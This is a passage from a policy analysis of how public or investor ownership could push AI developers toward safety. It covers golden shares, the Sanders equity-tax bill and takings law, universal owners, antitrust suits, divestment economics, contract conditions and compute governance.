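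The Class T share is the closest thing in the industry to a safety golden share. In one respect it is stronger, because its holder can appoint directors, who can set policy as well as block decisions. A public owner that held it would need no other stock. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than safety. Its current members include a former Federal Reserve chairman, the head of a global health charity and a physicist who advises the government on national security.

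The Sanders bill would override much of this structure, because it takes half of every class. Anthropic would issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share, both to the fund. If the votes of each class stayed the same in total, the general vote would divide like this:

- Public fund: half of 50.1% plus half of 49.9%, or 50%
- Founders' Class F share: 25.05%
- Other Class A shareholders: 24.95%

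The fund and the trust would then each have one Class T vote. Neither could replace most of the board without the other's agreement, so the sitting directors could stay for as long as the two disagreed.

### Takings and taxes

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including stock, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each and the government takes them all for $200 million. Shareholders could still argue in court that a normal buyer would have paid a premium for control.

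Everything the bill covers would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Control might be much cheaper than ownership, and Porcaro suggests that the government might be able to seize Anthropic at a steep discount to its $1.4 trillion target valuation. The price of control is very uncertain, as the two special shares show. The government could argue that they are worth very little because neither carries any right to profits. The founders could reply that control of a $1.4 trillion company is valuable, and a 20% premium would come to $280 billion. Under Anthropic's filing, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules if someone outside the trust obtained the Class T share.

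The Sanders bill avoids compensation by calling the transfer a tax. Courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, and Congress has wide power to tax business activity. The bill's weak point is that it requires payment in stock. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop, although it could have lowered their profits in other ways without paying. Shareholders would argue that half a company's stock is much like half a crop. The government would answer that *Horne* did not involve a tax and that no shareholder gives up an existing share. The second answer is weak, since a 10% stake loses half its value whether the government takes existing shares or receives new ones.

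The Constitution also requires Congress to divide taxes on owning property among the states by population, which would be unworkable for AI companies. The bill calls its charge an excise on "systemically important AI activity", but sets the amount by the company's equity rather than by how much AI work it does. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in August that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A company that sued could probably delay the law for years, even if it eventually lost.

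Taking equity as a condition of help is legally safer for the government than compelling a company to hand it over. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that this was unlawful but awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no standing to sue. But well-funded AI developers are unlikely to need such help. A mandatory golden share limited to safety would be easier to defend than taking half of a company, because it would leave shareholders with their profits and resemble ordinary regulation.

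### Effects on investment and new firms

Critics expect compelled stakes to drive investment away. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that the U.S. Senate bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and send work overseas, while R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* describes the bill as government control of computation. A supporter can answer that an established company will keep using the laboratories it has already built, whoever owns the stock. That answer works for a single transfer, but the bill also takes half of any new shares a company issues.

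Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $10 billion and private shareholders own the other half. The company raises $1 billion from new investors, which brings its value to $11 billion. The fund still owns half, so its stake grows from $5 billion to $5.5 billion although it paid nothing. The new investors own $1 billion, and the older private shareholders' stake falls from $5 billion to $4.5 billion. Every dollar the company raises therefore moves 50 cents from the older private shareholders to the fund. Giving shares to staff also costs the other private shareholders more. They would bear the full cost of a $1.5 million award, but only half of it in an ordinary company half owned by the state.

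Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and still attracts investment, but oil companies there can deduct what they spend on new fields, so the state bears most of the cost as well as taking most of the profit. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who adds that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds grew from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The AI fund could copy the Norwegian approach by paying for its half of each new share issue. In the example, it would put in $500 million and nobody would lose. But taxpayers would then have to provide money that the bill's supporters want to avoid spending.

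The $200 million threshold would do more damage to coverage. A company worth $10 billion with receipts of $199 million could cost its shareholders $5 billion by making a few more sales, so it would have a strong reason to keep its sales low, or to postpone selling anything while it trained larger models. The tax would then push some developers towards secretive research outside the public owner's reach. A stake that rose gradually, for example from 5% at $200 million in receipts to 50% at $5 billion, would weaken that incentive, and a golden share triggered by compute would cover developers that sold nothing.

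## Investor coalitions and owners with shares in every developer

Large investors already own part of every publicly traded AI developer, although Congress has not made any developer hand over shares. An index fund buys shares in nearly all listed companies, roughly in proportion to their size. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, dominate the index fund business, and Norway's government fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. An investor this diversified is called a universal owner. When a company causes harm, a universal owner holds shares in it and in many of the companies harmed.

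### When a universal owner gains from restraint

Suppose an investor owns 1% of every listed company. Delaying a model would cost one AI developer $10 billion in profit but would spare other listed companies $15 billion in expected losses from hacking. The investor would lose $100 million on the developer and gain $150 million on the rest, leaving it $50 million better off, while a founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would lose money.

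An investor that owns the same percentage of every company gains from restraint whenever the harm avoided across its portfolio exceeds the profit lost. If it instead owns 3% of the developer and 1% of everything else, it would oppose the delay, because it would lose $300 million and gain $150 million.

If a developer slows down, a universal owner can also lose more than the developer's lost profit suggests, because the owner holds shares in the developer's suppliers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of such spending goes to listed cloud companies and chipmakers, which would lose sales in a slowdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have so far priced speed rather than risk.

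Harm that falls outside the portfolio does not count in the investor's calculation. If the delay would prevent $40 billion of harm but only $8 billion of it would fall on listed companies, society gains $30 billion and the investor loses $20 million. The other $32 billion of harm might fall on households, public hospitals or people not yet born.

The financial argument for preventing catastrophes is very strong in theory. If the world's listed companies were worth $100 trillion, lowering the chance of losing all of it by one in 10,000 would be worth $10 billion to their shareholders, as much as the delay costs. But nobody can measure such a small change in the risk from one model, so an investor who doubts the danger can easily value the reduction at zero.

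#### Why a universal owner may leave a coverage gap

A universal owner also recovers most of the profit that one developer loses to its rivals. In the earlier market of three equal developers, a safety standard at one firm cut its profit by 324, while its two rivals each gained 144. An investor with equal stakes in all three therefore bears its share of a net loss of only 36. If the standard also halves the risk from each unit that covered firms sell, the totals are as follows:

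| Firms covered | Fall in the three firms' combined profit | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 9.75 |
| Two | 162 | 22.5 |
| Three | 378 | 38.25 |

An investor with shares in every developer can influence the whole market but may still have no reason to close the coverage gap. If each unit of risk costs the rest of its portfolio 5, covering one firm saves 49 and costs 36, while covering all three saves 191 and costs 378. The investor would then prefer one careful developer and two careless ones. It would want all three covered only if a unit of risk cost the portfolio more than about 13.7.

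Fund managers have a weaker incentive than their clients to press developers for restraint. If restraint adds $50 million to a fund and the manager charges 0.1% a year, the manager earns only $50,000 more each year. A rival manager whose clients hold the same shares benefits without doing the work. Some legal scholars therefore expect index funds to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer to their executives. Others reply that managers this large still have a lot of money at stake, and that one policy on a common problem costs little to apply to thousands of companies.

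### Evidence from climate campaigns

Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, compared companies' emissions between 2005 and 2018 with the Big Three's stake in each. An increase of one standard deviation in Big Three ownership was associated with emissions about 2% lower. The link was concentrated in companies where the Big Three held large stakes, and it grew stronger as they made more public commitments on the environment.

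The Big Three might have owned more of the companies that were becoming cleaner anyway. To test this, Azar, Duro, Ormazabal and colleagues (2021) used two American share indexes, one for the thousand largest companies and one for the next two thousand. Companies near the boundary are almost the same size, so which index they land in is partly chance. Those that land in the smaller-company index tend to attract more Big Three money, and their emissions later fell. The study is good evidence that ownership matters, but a 2% reduction is small.

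A company can also lower its emissions by selling a dirty factory. Duchin, Gao and Xu found in *Sustainability or Greenwashing* that American companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to owners under less pressure, and the plants' pollution did not fall. An AI developer could similarly sell or license a risky model to a company that its investors don't watch.

The best evidence on joint campaigns comes from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026), in *Coordinated Engagements*, studied 31 PRI projects that began between 2007 and 2015. Across these projects, 224 investment organisations pressed 960 listed companies in 63 countries on environmental and social issues. An average engagement took about two years and involved 26 investors, nearly all of them based outside the company's home country. The investors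 achieved their goal 52.7% of the time.

PRI assigned lead investors to 15 of the projects and ran the others without them. Dimson and colleagues found that having a leader raised the success rate by 23% to 31%, after adjusting for the companies and investors involved. Success was even more common when the leader came from the company's own country. Leaders also tended to hold larger stakes, which gives them less reason to leave the work to others. PRI did not choose the projects with leaders at random, so unmeasured differences may explain some of the effect.

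A public fund with shares in every American developer would fit this description of a good leader, and it could persuade pension funds that lack technical staff to join. But investors in the climate and social campaigns probably asked for easier things than a long pause in AI training. Companies in the campaigns with leaders became more profitable after the campaign began, whereas a developer that stops training while its rivals continue will probably lose money.

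#### Climate Action 100+ and the members who left

The largest investor coalition so far, Climate Action 100+, began in 2017 and grew to about 700 investors, who managed $68 trillion. They pressed the highest-emitting companies to cut emissions, disclose climate risks and make their boards responsible for the problem. By 2022 about three-quarters of the roughly 160 target companies had pledged to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Far fewer had changed their spending plans to match, and many governments were making the same demand, so it is hard to tell how much the coalition achieved.

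In February 2024, State Street and JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm left the investor coalition Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. The coalition had recently asked members to do more to make companies carry out their climate plans, and State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting. Republican politicians had also been threatening climate coalitions with antitrust action. The coalition kept hundreds of members but lost some of its largest investors. An owner of AI companies could likewise lose allies in a coalition if membership becomes legally riskier for them.

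### What investors have asked of AI companies

Investors in AI companies have mostly asked for information. The resolutions with the best-known results came in 2024.

| Company and meeting | Report requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | How the company uses AI, and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Misinformation from generative AI | about 17% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | How the company uses AI, and its ethical guidelines | about 43% |
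| Alphabet, June 2024 | Misinformation from generative AI | about 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | How the company obtains data to train AI | about 36% |

Resolutions at Meta and Alphabet get low support partly because the founders have extra votes. If a founder casts 60% of the votes against a resolution, it gets 20% when half of the remaining votes support it, and it fails even if all of them do. Even a resolution that passes is normally advisory, though a large vote in favor can embarrass a board into acting.

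In 2025 a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, brought resolutions about training data to Apple and Amazon, and both failed. Neither resolution asked the company to delay a model or stop training. A cautious fund manager can more easily support a request for a report than one for a delay or halt, and a report requires little of the company.

In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's fund, published its expectations of companies that develop or use AI: boards should take responsibility for AI, companies should explain how they use it, and they should manage its risks in proportion to the danger. It also called for regulation, and it voted for the 2024 resolution at Apple. The fund is the closest existing example of a public owner with shares in almost every listed developer, but it controls none of them.

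No investor coalition on AI yet compares with Climate Action 100+. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, has coordinated investors since 2022 to ask technology companies for principles on ethical AI. Such principles usually cover fairness, privacy and human rights, and may not mention weapons or loss of control. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest more precise questions, which investors could put to any developer: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside the company can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An answer should include a name, a date, a number, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested.

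The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made such campaigns harder in 2025. In February it warned that an investor with more than 5% of a company might have to file much fuller disclosures if it made its votes for directors conditional on the company meeting a demand. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. In November the SEC said that, for the coming annual-meeting season, it would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding shareholder resolutions, so companies could exclude more of them on their own judgment.

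### What stock market listings changed

Most index funds cannot buy a developer's shares until it lists, and Norway's fund can generally own only companies that are listed or about to list. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore allowed universal owners to buy shares in one of the leading developers. It also required the company to publish regular accounts and warn investors about its main risks. But under the company's voting structure, outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders and the trust.

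New shareholders also have to wait before they can propose a resolution. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor who has held shares for only a year needs at least $25,000 worth. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing could not qualify until November 2027.

The listing may make it easier to ask Anthropic to accept a loss for the sake of others. Directors of an ordinary American company owe their duties to the company and to its shareholders as owners of that company, not to those shareholders' other investments. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects.

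OpenAI is still private, so a coalition has to work through its existing investors. Microsoft's shareholders, for example, could ask the company to use its contracts with OpenAI to obtain test results. Meta is listed, but Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which lets foreign funds buy their shares. But Chinese local-government funds had already invested in Z.ai, and neither company is likely to do what foreign shareholders ask if Beijing objects. A volunteer project that publishes open-weight models may have no shares.

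### Antitrust law and owners of competing companies

A common owner can profit by restraining its companies even when this does not improve safety. If an owner of all three developers in the example persuaded them to cut their total sales from 67.5 units to 45, the price would rise from 32.5 to 55 and their combined profit from 1,519 to 2,025, at their customers' expense. Courts therefore have reason to be suspicious of an owner that slows several rivals at once, whatever its stated purpose.

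#### The coal case against the Big Three

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal producers to reduce output. The complaint alleges that coal companies followed the asset managers' "commands" instead of market prices (*Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). Two more states have since joined, and NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, lists all thirteen.

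The states rely on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares in ways that may substantially reduce competition, with an exception for purely passive investors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the case continue, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The judge cited the managers' membership of climate coalitions and their votes against coal company directors as evidence that could support the claims. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling did not establish that the managers had broken the law.

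The managers deny the allegations. Their lawyers argued that no manager had told a coal producer to cut output, and that output rose in the years at issue, according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). BlackRock also blames falling demand from power stations for coal's longer-term decline. Leaving a coalition may not end the legal risk, since the states argue that the managers' shareholdings threaten competition even after the managers leave, according to Claims Journal's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

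Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to urge any company to reduce carbon emissions or threaten to sell shares to influence a company. It also had to leave PRI, the network behind the campaigns that Dimson and colleagues studied. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) noted in April that BlackRock and State Street were still contesting the lawsuit. In May they were asking the judge to remove claims based on retail electricity prices, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

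Nguyen (2026), in *DOJ plans to take over Texas' Planned Parenthood lawsuit*, reported in November that the Texas attorney general's office was passing from a Republican to a Democrat. The new attorney general could drop Texas's claims, but the other twelve states could continue the case without Texas.

Vanguard's settlement requires it to vote only to seek the best long-term returns for the investors in each fund. This leaves some room for the universal-owner argument, because if an AI model threatened a thousand other companies in a fund, asking its developer for stronger safeguards could serve those returns. Vanguard may still prefer not to test that interpretation, having just paid $29.5 million to settle.

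#### The subscribers' suit over an AI slowdown

AI companies can face similar accusations without a common owner. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow progress and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. Much of their evidence is public, including Amodei's essay of 12 September and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the same day.

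The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The subscribers object to companies replacing their separate decisions with a joint one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

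No ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December 2026. The subscribers will have to show that the executives made an agreement rather than merely endorsed the same idea. If they can, the companies may find it hard to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary because low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that judgments about the value of competition belong to Congress.

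Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI could begin some of the work without one. Both can be right, because a company can let in outside evaluators on its own, but agreeing with rivals on a maximum rate of progress is much riskier.

#### What a public owner could ask of several developers

A federal agency that held shares in every developer would be harder to sue under antitrust law than BlackRock. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the Postal Service, as part of the government, was not subject to that law. The developers would not automatically share the agency's protection, and neither would private funds that joined its campaign. A separately incorporated public fund might not have it either, so Congress would need to specify whether antitrust law applied to such a fund when creating it.

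Without such a law, the owner is safest if it publishes its safety expectations, gives its reasons and lets each developer decide how to respond. It could ask every developer to report what its tests found and who can stop a release. It should be more careful with questions about future training runs or launch dates, and should never pass one company's answers to another. In the coal case, the states allege that the managers pressed producers to disclose their future output, and the judge counted this as part of a plausible agreement to restrain competition.

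## Divestment and conditions on contracts

An investor that cannot persuade a developer can sell its shares and publicly explain why. A public owner can also have the firms it controls refuse to buy from or supply a developer that skips safety tests. Either method could in principle influence a developer in which the owner has few or no votes.

### How selling shares could slow a developer

Divestment means selling a company's shares in protest at its conduct. The buyer pays the seller, so the sale takes no money from the company and can affect it only through the share price. When some investors refuse to hold the shares, others must hold more of them, and they will do so only at a lower price. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require on their money. Projects that would have barely broken even then lose money, so the company invests less.

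The effect is tiny, according to Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They derive an approximate formula:

Rise in cost of capital = M × V × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, and V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market. g is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold the targeted companies' shares, and ρ is the correlation between the returns of these companies and those of other companies. If ρ is 1, the two groups of shares are perfect substitutes, and the remaining investors need no incentive to swap one for the other.

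For socially responsible investing in the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen set M at 6%, V at 27%, g at 2% and ρ at 0.93. With these values, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The rise is still only 8 basis points with a trade group's much higher count of such investors, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that responsible investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

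Now suppose a public fund and its allies own 5% of all shares and sell out of one AI developer that makes up 2% of the market. The developer's returns have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the market and are twice as volatile. The formula above assumes equal volatility, and doubling it multiplies the result by four:

6% × 2% × 0.05/0.95 × (1 − 0.36) × 4 = 0.016%

If investors required a 10% return before the divestment, a $10 billion data centre had to earn $1 billion a year. Afterwards it has to earn $1.0016 billion. A company that expects far more than that from its next model will build the data centre anyway. To raise the developer's cost of capital by a full percentage point, the sellers would need to hold about three-quarters of all investors' wealth.

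Studies of share prices mostly suggest that divestment has little effect. When companies joined a well-known index of responsible firms, their shares rose by about 0.24%, which Berk and van Binsbergen could not distinguish from zero. The divestment from South Africa under apartheid, campaigners' best-known success, had no measurable effect on South African share prices in a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan. But some newer research finds that climate-minded investors have raised polluters' financing costs, so the question is still open.

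### What dearer capital does to a risky firm

If divestment did make capital more expensive for the targeted firms, it might make them behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that high-polluting companies emit more per unit of output when their capital becomes more expensive, while low-polluting companies hardly change when theirs gets cheaper.

Low-polluting firms have few emissions left to cut. Hartzmark and Shue sorted firms into fifths by emissions relative to output, and the average firm in the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the average firm in the cleanest. They compare the insurer Travelers, which emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon in 2021, with the building-materials company Martin Marietta, which emitted 5.1 million. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would reduce carbon by less than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta.

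When capital costs more, high polluters become dirtier, because cleaner production costs money now and pays back slowly. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that can earn 100 by releasing a model today, or spend a year on safeguards and then earn 112. At a 10% cost of capital, the 112 is worth 101.8 today, so the developer waits. At 14%, it is worth 98.2, so the developer releases the model now.

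Hartzmark and Shue study all kinds of changes in financing costs, including those that follow good or bad years for a whole industry, and assume that firms would respond to divestment in the same way. They also accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would reduce a polluter's total emissions by shrinking the firm. An investor who wants less frontier AI altogether could therefore still favour divestment, but it would have to raise the cost of capital much more than any campaign has so far.

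### Selling out or staying to vote

A shareholder who sells also gives up a vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a model where each company can pay a fixed cost to prevent some harm to the public. A shareholder with a small stake in many companies bears almost none of that cost at any one company, so if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, they will vote to prevent the harm whenever it exceeds the cost.

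Investors must care much more about others for divestment to work than for voting to work. Broccardo and colleagues use the example of DuPont, a chemical company that could have prevented $350 million of harm from pollution by spending $19 million. If every company faced that choice, nobody would divest unless the most public-spirited investors valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about four cents of their own money. Voting would work if most shareholders were each willing to give up 19 cents for society to gain $331 million.

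Even when many investors divest, proportionally fewer companies reform, because other investors buy the shares. Suppose preventing the harm costs 80% as much as the extra profit that investors require for bearing a company's risk. In the model, divestment by 20% of investors then reforms only 7% of companies, and divestment by half of them reforms 30%. Divesting from a single company has no effect, because investors exchange its shares for those of similar companies. The effect in the AI example above was small but positive because the developer was assumed to be riskier than other companies and only a partial substitute for them.

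*Exit versus Voice* favours divestment when most shareholders care only about money, because a vote then achieves nothing. Divestment can also attract publicity each time a well-known institution joins in. But it works only if companies believe that the sellers will stay away from unreformed firms. Once some companies have reformed, the sellers will be tempted to swap their shares in those companies for shares in unreformed ones, which cost the same and earn more. Norway's fund is better placed to convince companies that it will stay away because it regularly publishes its holdings.

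The case for staying invested depends on having votes that can change a company's decisions. Broccardo and colleagues expect that founders who anticipate shareholder pressure will protect themselves with unequal voting rights, as the founders of Meta and Anthropic have done. A public fund with ordinary shares in either company would lose little influence by selling them, but the sale would probably achieve little beyond a few days of news coverage.

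### When the sale itself is leakage

A public owner that controls a developer has much more to lose by selling. Its standard binds the firm only while the owner has control, so a sale to a buyer that doesn't care about the standard leaves the whole firm uncovered.

The trade in polluting factories shows how this can happen. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, followed 888 sales between 2000 and 2020 and compared the sold plants' toxic releases with those of unsold plants. Pollution did not fall at the sold plants, or at the buyers' and sellers' other plants.

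A damaging environmental incident nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant. Buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than sellers to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental and social rating. Many buyers already supplied the seller, bought from it or ran a joint venture with it, so Duchin and colleagues suspect that sellers often kept access to what the plant made. The sellers' ratings still improved, and their chance of facing action from the Environmental Protection Agency fell by 4 to 8 points, compared with an average chance of 7.4% across the sample.

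Companies choose which plants to sell, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But Duchin and colleagues found no sign that the sold plants were obsolete or that sellers replaced them with cleaner ones. Sales of plants that released no toxic chemicals did not produce a similar rise in ratings.

Since pollution at the plants stayed the same, the leakage rate was about 100%. Selling an AI developer could produce a higher rate. Suppose a fund's standard has cut a laboratory's risk from 100 units to 50. The fund sells to an investor who abandons the standard, and the risk returns to 100. Risk among the fund's own companies falls by 50 while risk elsewhere rises by 100, a leakage rate of 200%. The fund could truthfully report that it no longer owned anything dangerous, even though total risk had risen by 50 units.

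A public owner with a majority can refuse such a sale, but private shareholders can find it hard to prevent one even if most of them oppose it. Suppose a careful developer is worth $100 billion with its safety standard and $110 billion without it. A bidder offers $105 billion and announces that, once it has a majority, it will buy out the remaining holders at a price that values the company at only $102 billion. Each small shareholder does better by accepting, whatever the others do, so the bid succeeds. Broccardo and colleagues call the result an "amoral drift", though they note that American companies now have strong defences against hostile bids.

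If the fund needs the money, it can write the standard into the company's charter before selling, keep a golden share, and accept a lower price. A stake that would fetch $10 billion without conditions might fetch $9.5 billion with them, in which case the public would pay $500 million to keep the standard. Selling a non-voting stake also requires care, because the buyer may gain votes the seller never had. Anthropic states in its filing that its business partners' non-voting shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

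The owner should also watch its firm's smaller transactions. If a publicly owned developer licensed its riskiest model to a partner and then bought the results back, it would be doing what many of the factory owners did. Duchin and colleagues recommend that regulators and ratings count pollution along a company's whole supply chain. An owner could likewise apply its standard to every model its firm sells, licenses or relies on.

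### Passing a standard down the supply chain

A publicly owned firm can put safety conditions into its contracts with developers that the public does not own. A publicly controlled bank or hospital group could buy AI services only from developers that let outsiders test their models. A publicly controlled cloud provider or data centre could require the same of developers that rent its computers. An owned company that buys chips in bulk would have less direct influence on developers, because its contract is with the chipmaker. It could ask for security features that the chipmaker might then find cheaper to include in every chip, including those it sells to other developers.

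Dai, Liang and Ng (2021), in *Socially responsible corporate customers*, used international data on companies and their suppliers and found that responsible conduct spread from customers to suppliers but not in the other direction. Responsible companies might have chosen responsible partners, so the researchers also compared customers whose shareholders had narrowly passed a proposal on social responsibility with customers whose shareholders had narrowly rejected one. The two groups should be much alike apart from the result of the vote, and the comparison again pointed to an effect on suppliers, as did a test based on product scandals.

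Customers both chose suppliers that resembled them and influenced their suppliers' decisions. Only influence makes an existing developer safer. If careful customers all choose the most careful developer, the others carry on as before with customers who ask for less. Dai and colleagues found that joint efforts made both customers and suppliers more efficient and more valuable, though only the customers' sales later grew faster. A supplier may therefore benefit from agreeing to a customer's requests. However, their measure covers social responsibility in general, and delaying a release could cost an AI developer far more than a typical supplier's reforms.

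Although a cloud provider is the developer's supplier, its conditions could achieve more than this evidence suggests, because scarce computing power is harder to replace than ordinary supplies. Amazon and Google also resell Anthropic's models. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, gives the main figures from a confidential draft of the company's prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026. Sales through the two companies' clouds made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. Both companies also invest in Anthropic and compete with it in AI. A public owner that controlled such a cloud could refuse to sell an untested model as well as to run it. A cloud provider with its own AI models could also use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival, so the conditions would need to apply equally to its own models and the rival's.

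### Which conditions could bind a developer in 2026

Investors have the least bargaining power. A company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, can raise $5 billion by selling a 0.3% stake to investors who set no conditions. A fund that offers the same $5 billion on the condition that the company adopt a costly safeguard will probably lose the deal. Google and Meta have profits from other businesses and may not need the money.

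A fund can improve its chances of influencing developers by paying for the projects it wants. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that responsible investors achieve most when they finance projects that would otherwise lose money, since nobody else will. If a secure data centre costs $2 billion and would be worth only $1.7 billion to a developer, a fund that contributes $300 million can get it built and set the terms. Withholding money from a profitable model achieves nothing if another investor provides the money instead.

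Cloud providers have more power, though mostly when they sign a contract. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A public owner that bought one of these providers would take over its existing contracts and could add conditions only at renewal or when the developer wanted more capacity. Anthropic could also move some of its work to its other suppliers.

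Customers can act faster. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its computing bill however much it sells. But its largest customers now provide a smaller share of its revenue. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12%. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

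Each of those five customers therefore accounts for about 5% of sales on average, or $3 billion a year for a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on the computing that served its customers. If the developer spent a similar share, losing one such customer would reduce its annual profit by about $2.5 billion. It would accept a testing requirement that cost $200 million to keep that customer, but it would refuse to delay every release at a cost of $5 billion unless several large customers demanded it together.

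A contract condition also has to cover more than the customer who asks for it. A developer usually sells the same model to everyone, so a test before release protects all its users, while extra monitoring may cover only that customer's account.

| Condition | Who benefits | Prospects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before a model goes on sale | Everyone the model could affect | Good, because the developer pays once |
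| Stronger protection of model weights | Everyone the model could affect | Fair, depending on how capable a thief it must stop |
| Screening and logs of how people use the model | Mainly that customer | Good, but narrow |
| A month's delay before every release | Everyone the model could affect | Poor, unless many customers ask |
| A limit on training larger models | Everyone the model could affect | Very poor |

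A customer's contract does not automatically cover models that the developer uses only internally. The customer could ask for tests of those models too, but would find it difficult to check what the developer reported.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard it is to influence a well-financed developer. Anthropic kept growing even though a condition passed down the supply chain banned defence contractors from using its models in government work. But refusing to buy sometimes works. Broccardo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which 24 of 90 consumer boycotts at least partly succeeded, perhaps more through bad publicity than lost sales. They also expect boycotts by highly qualified workers to be more effective than consumer boycotts when the workers are hard to replace, as leading AI researchers still are.

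Customers may lose their power to leave. Anthropic is offering large customers lower rates for signing multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. A publicly owned customer that accepts should include its safety conditions in the contract, with a right to leave if the developer breaks them. Investors, however, could gain power if sales stopped growing. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for its computing commitments, and a developer that falls behind on such payments can no longer refuse money just because conditions are attached.

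## Publicly owned compute and cloud services

A public owner can also rent out its own computers and make safety testing a condition of using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so that condition could cover developers in which the public holds no shares.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for governing AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, but anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to control:

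- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide.
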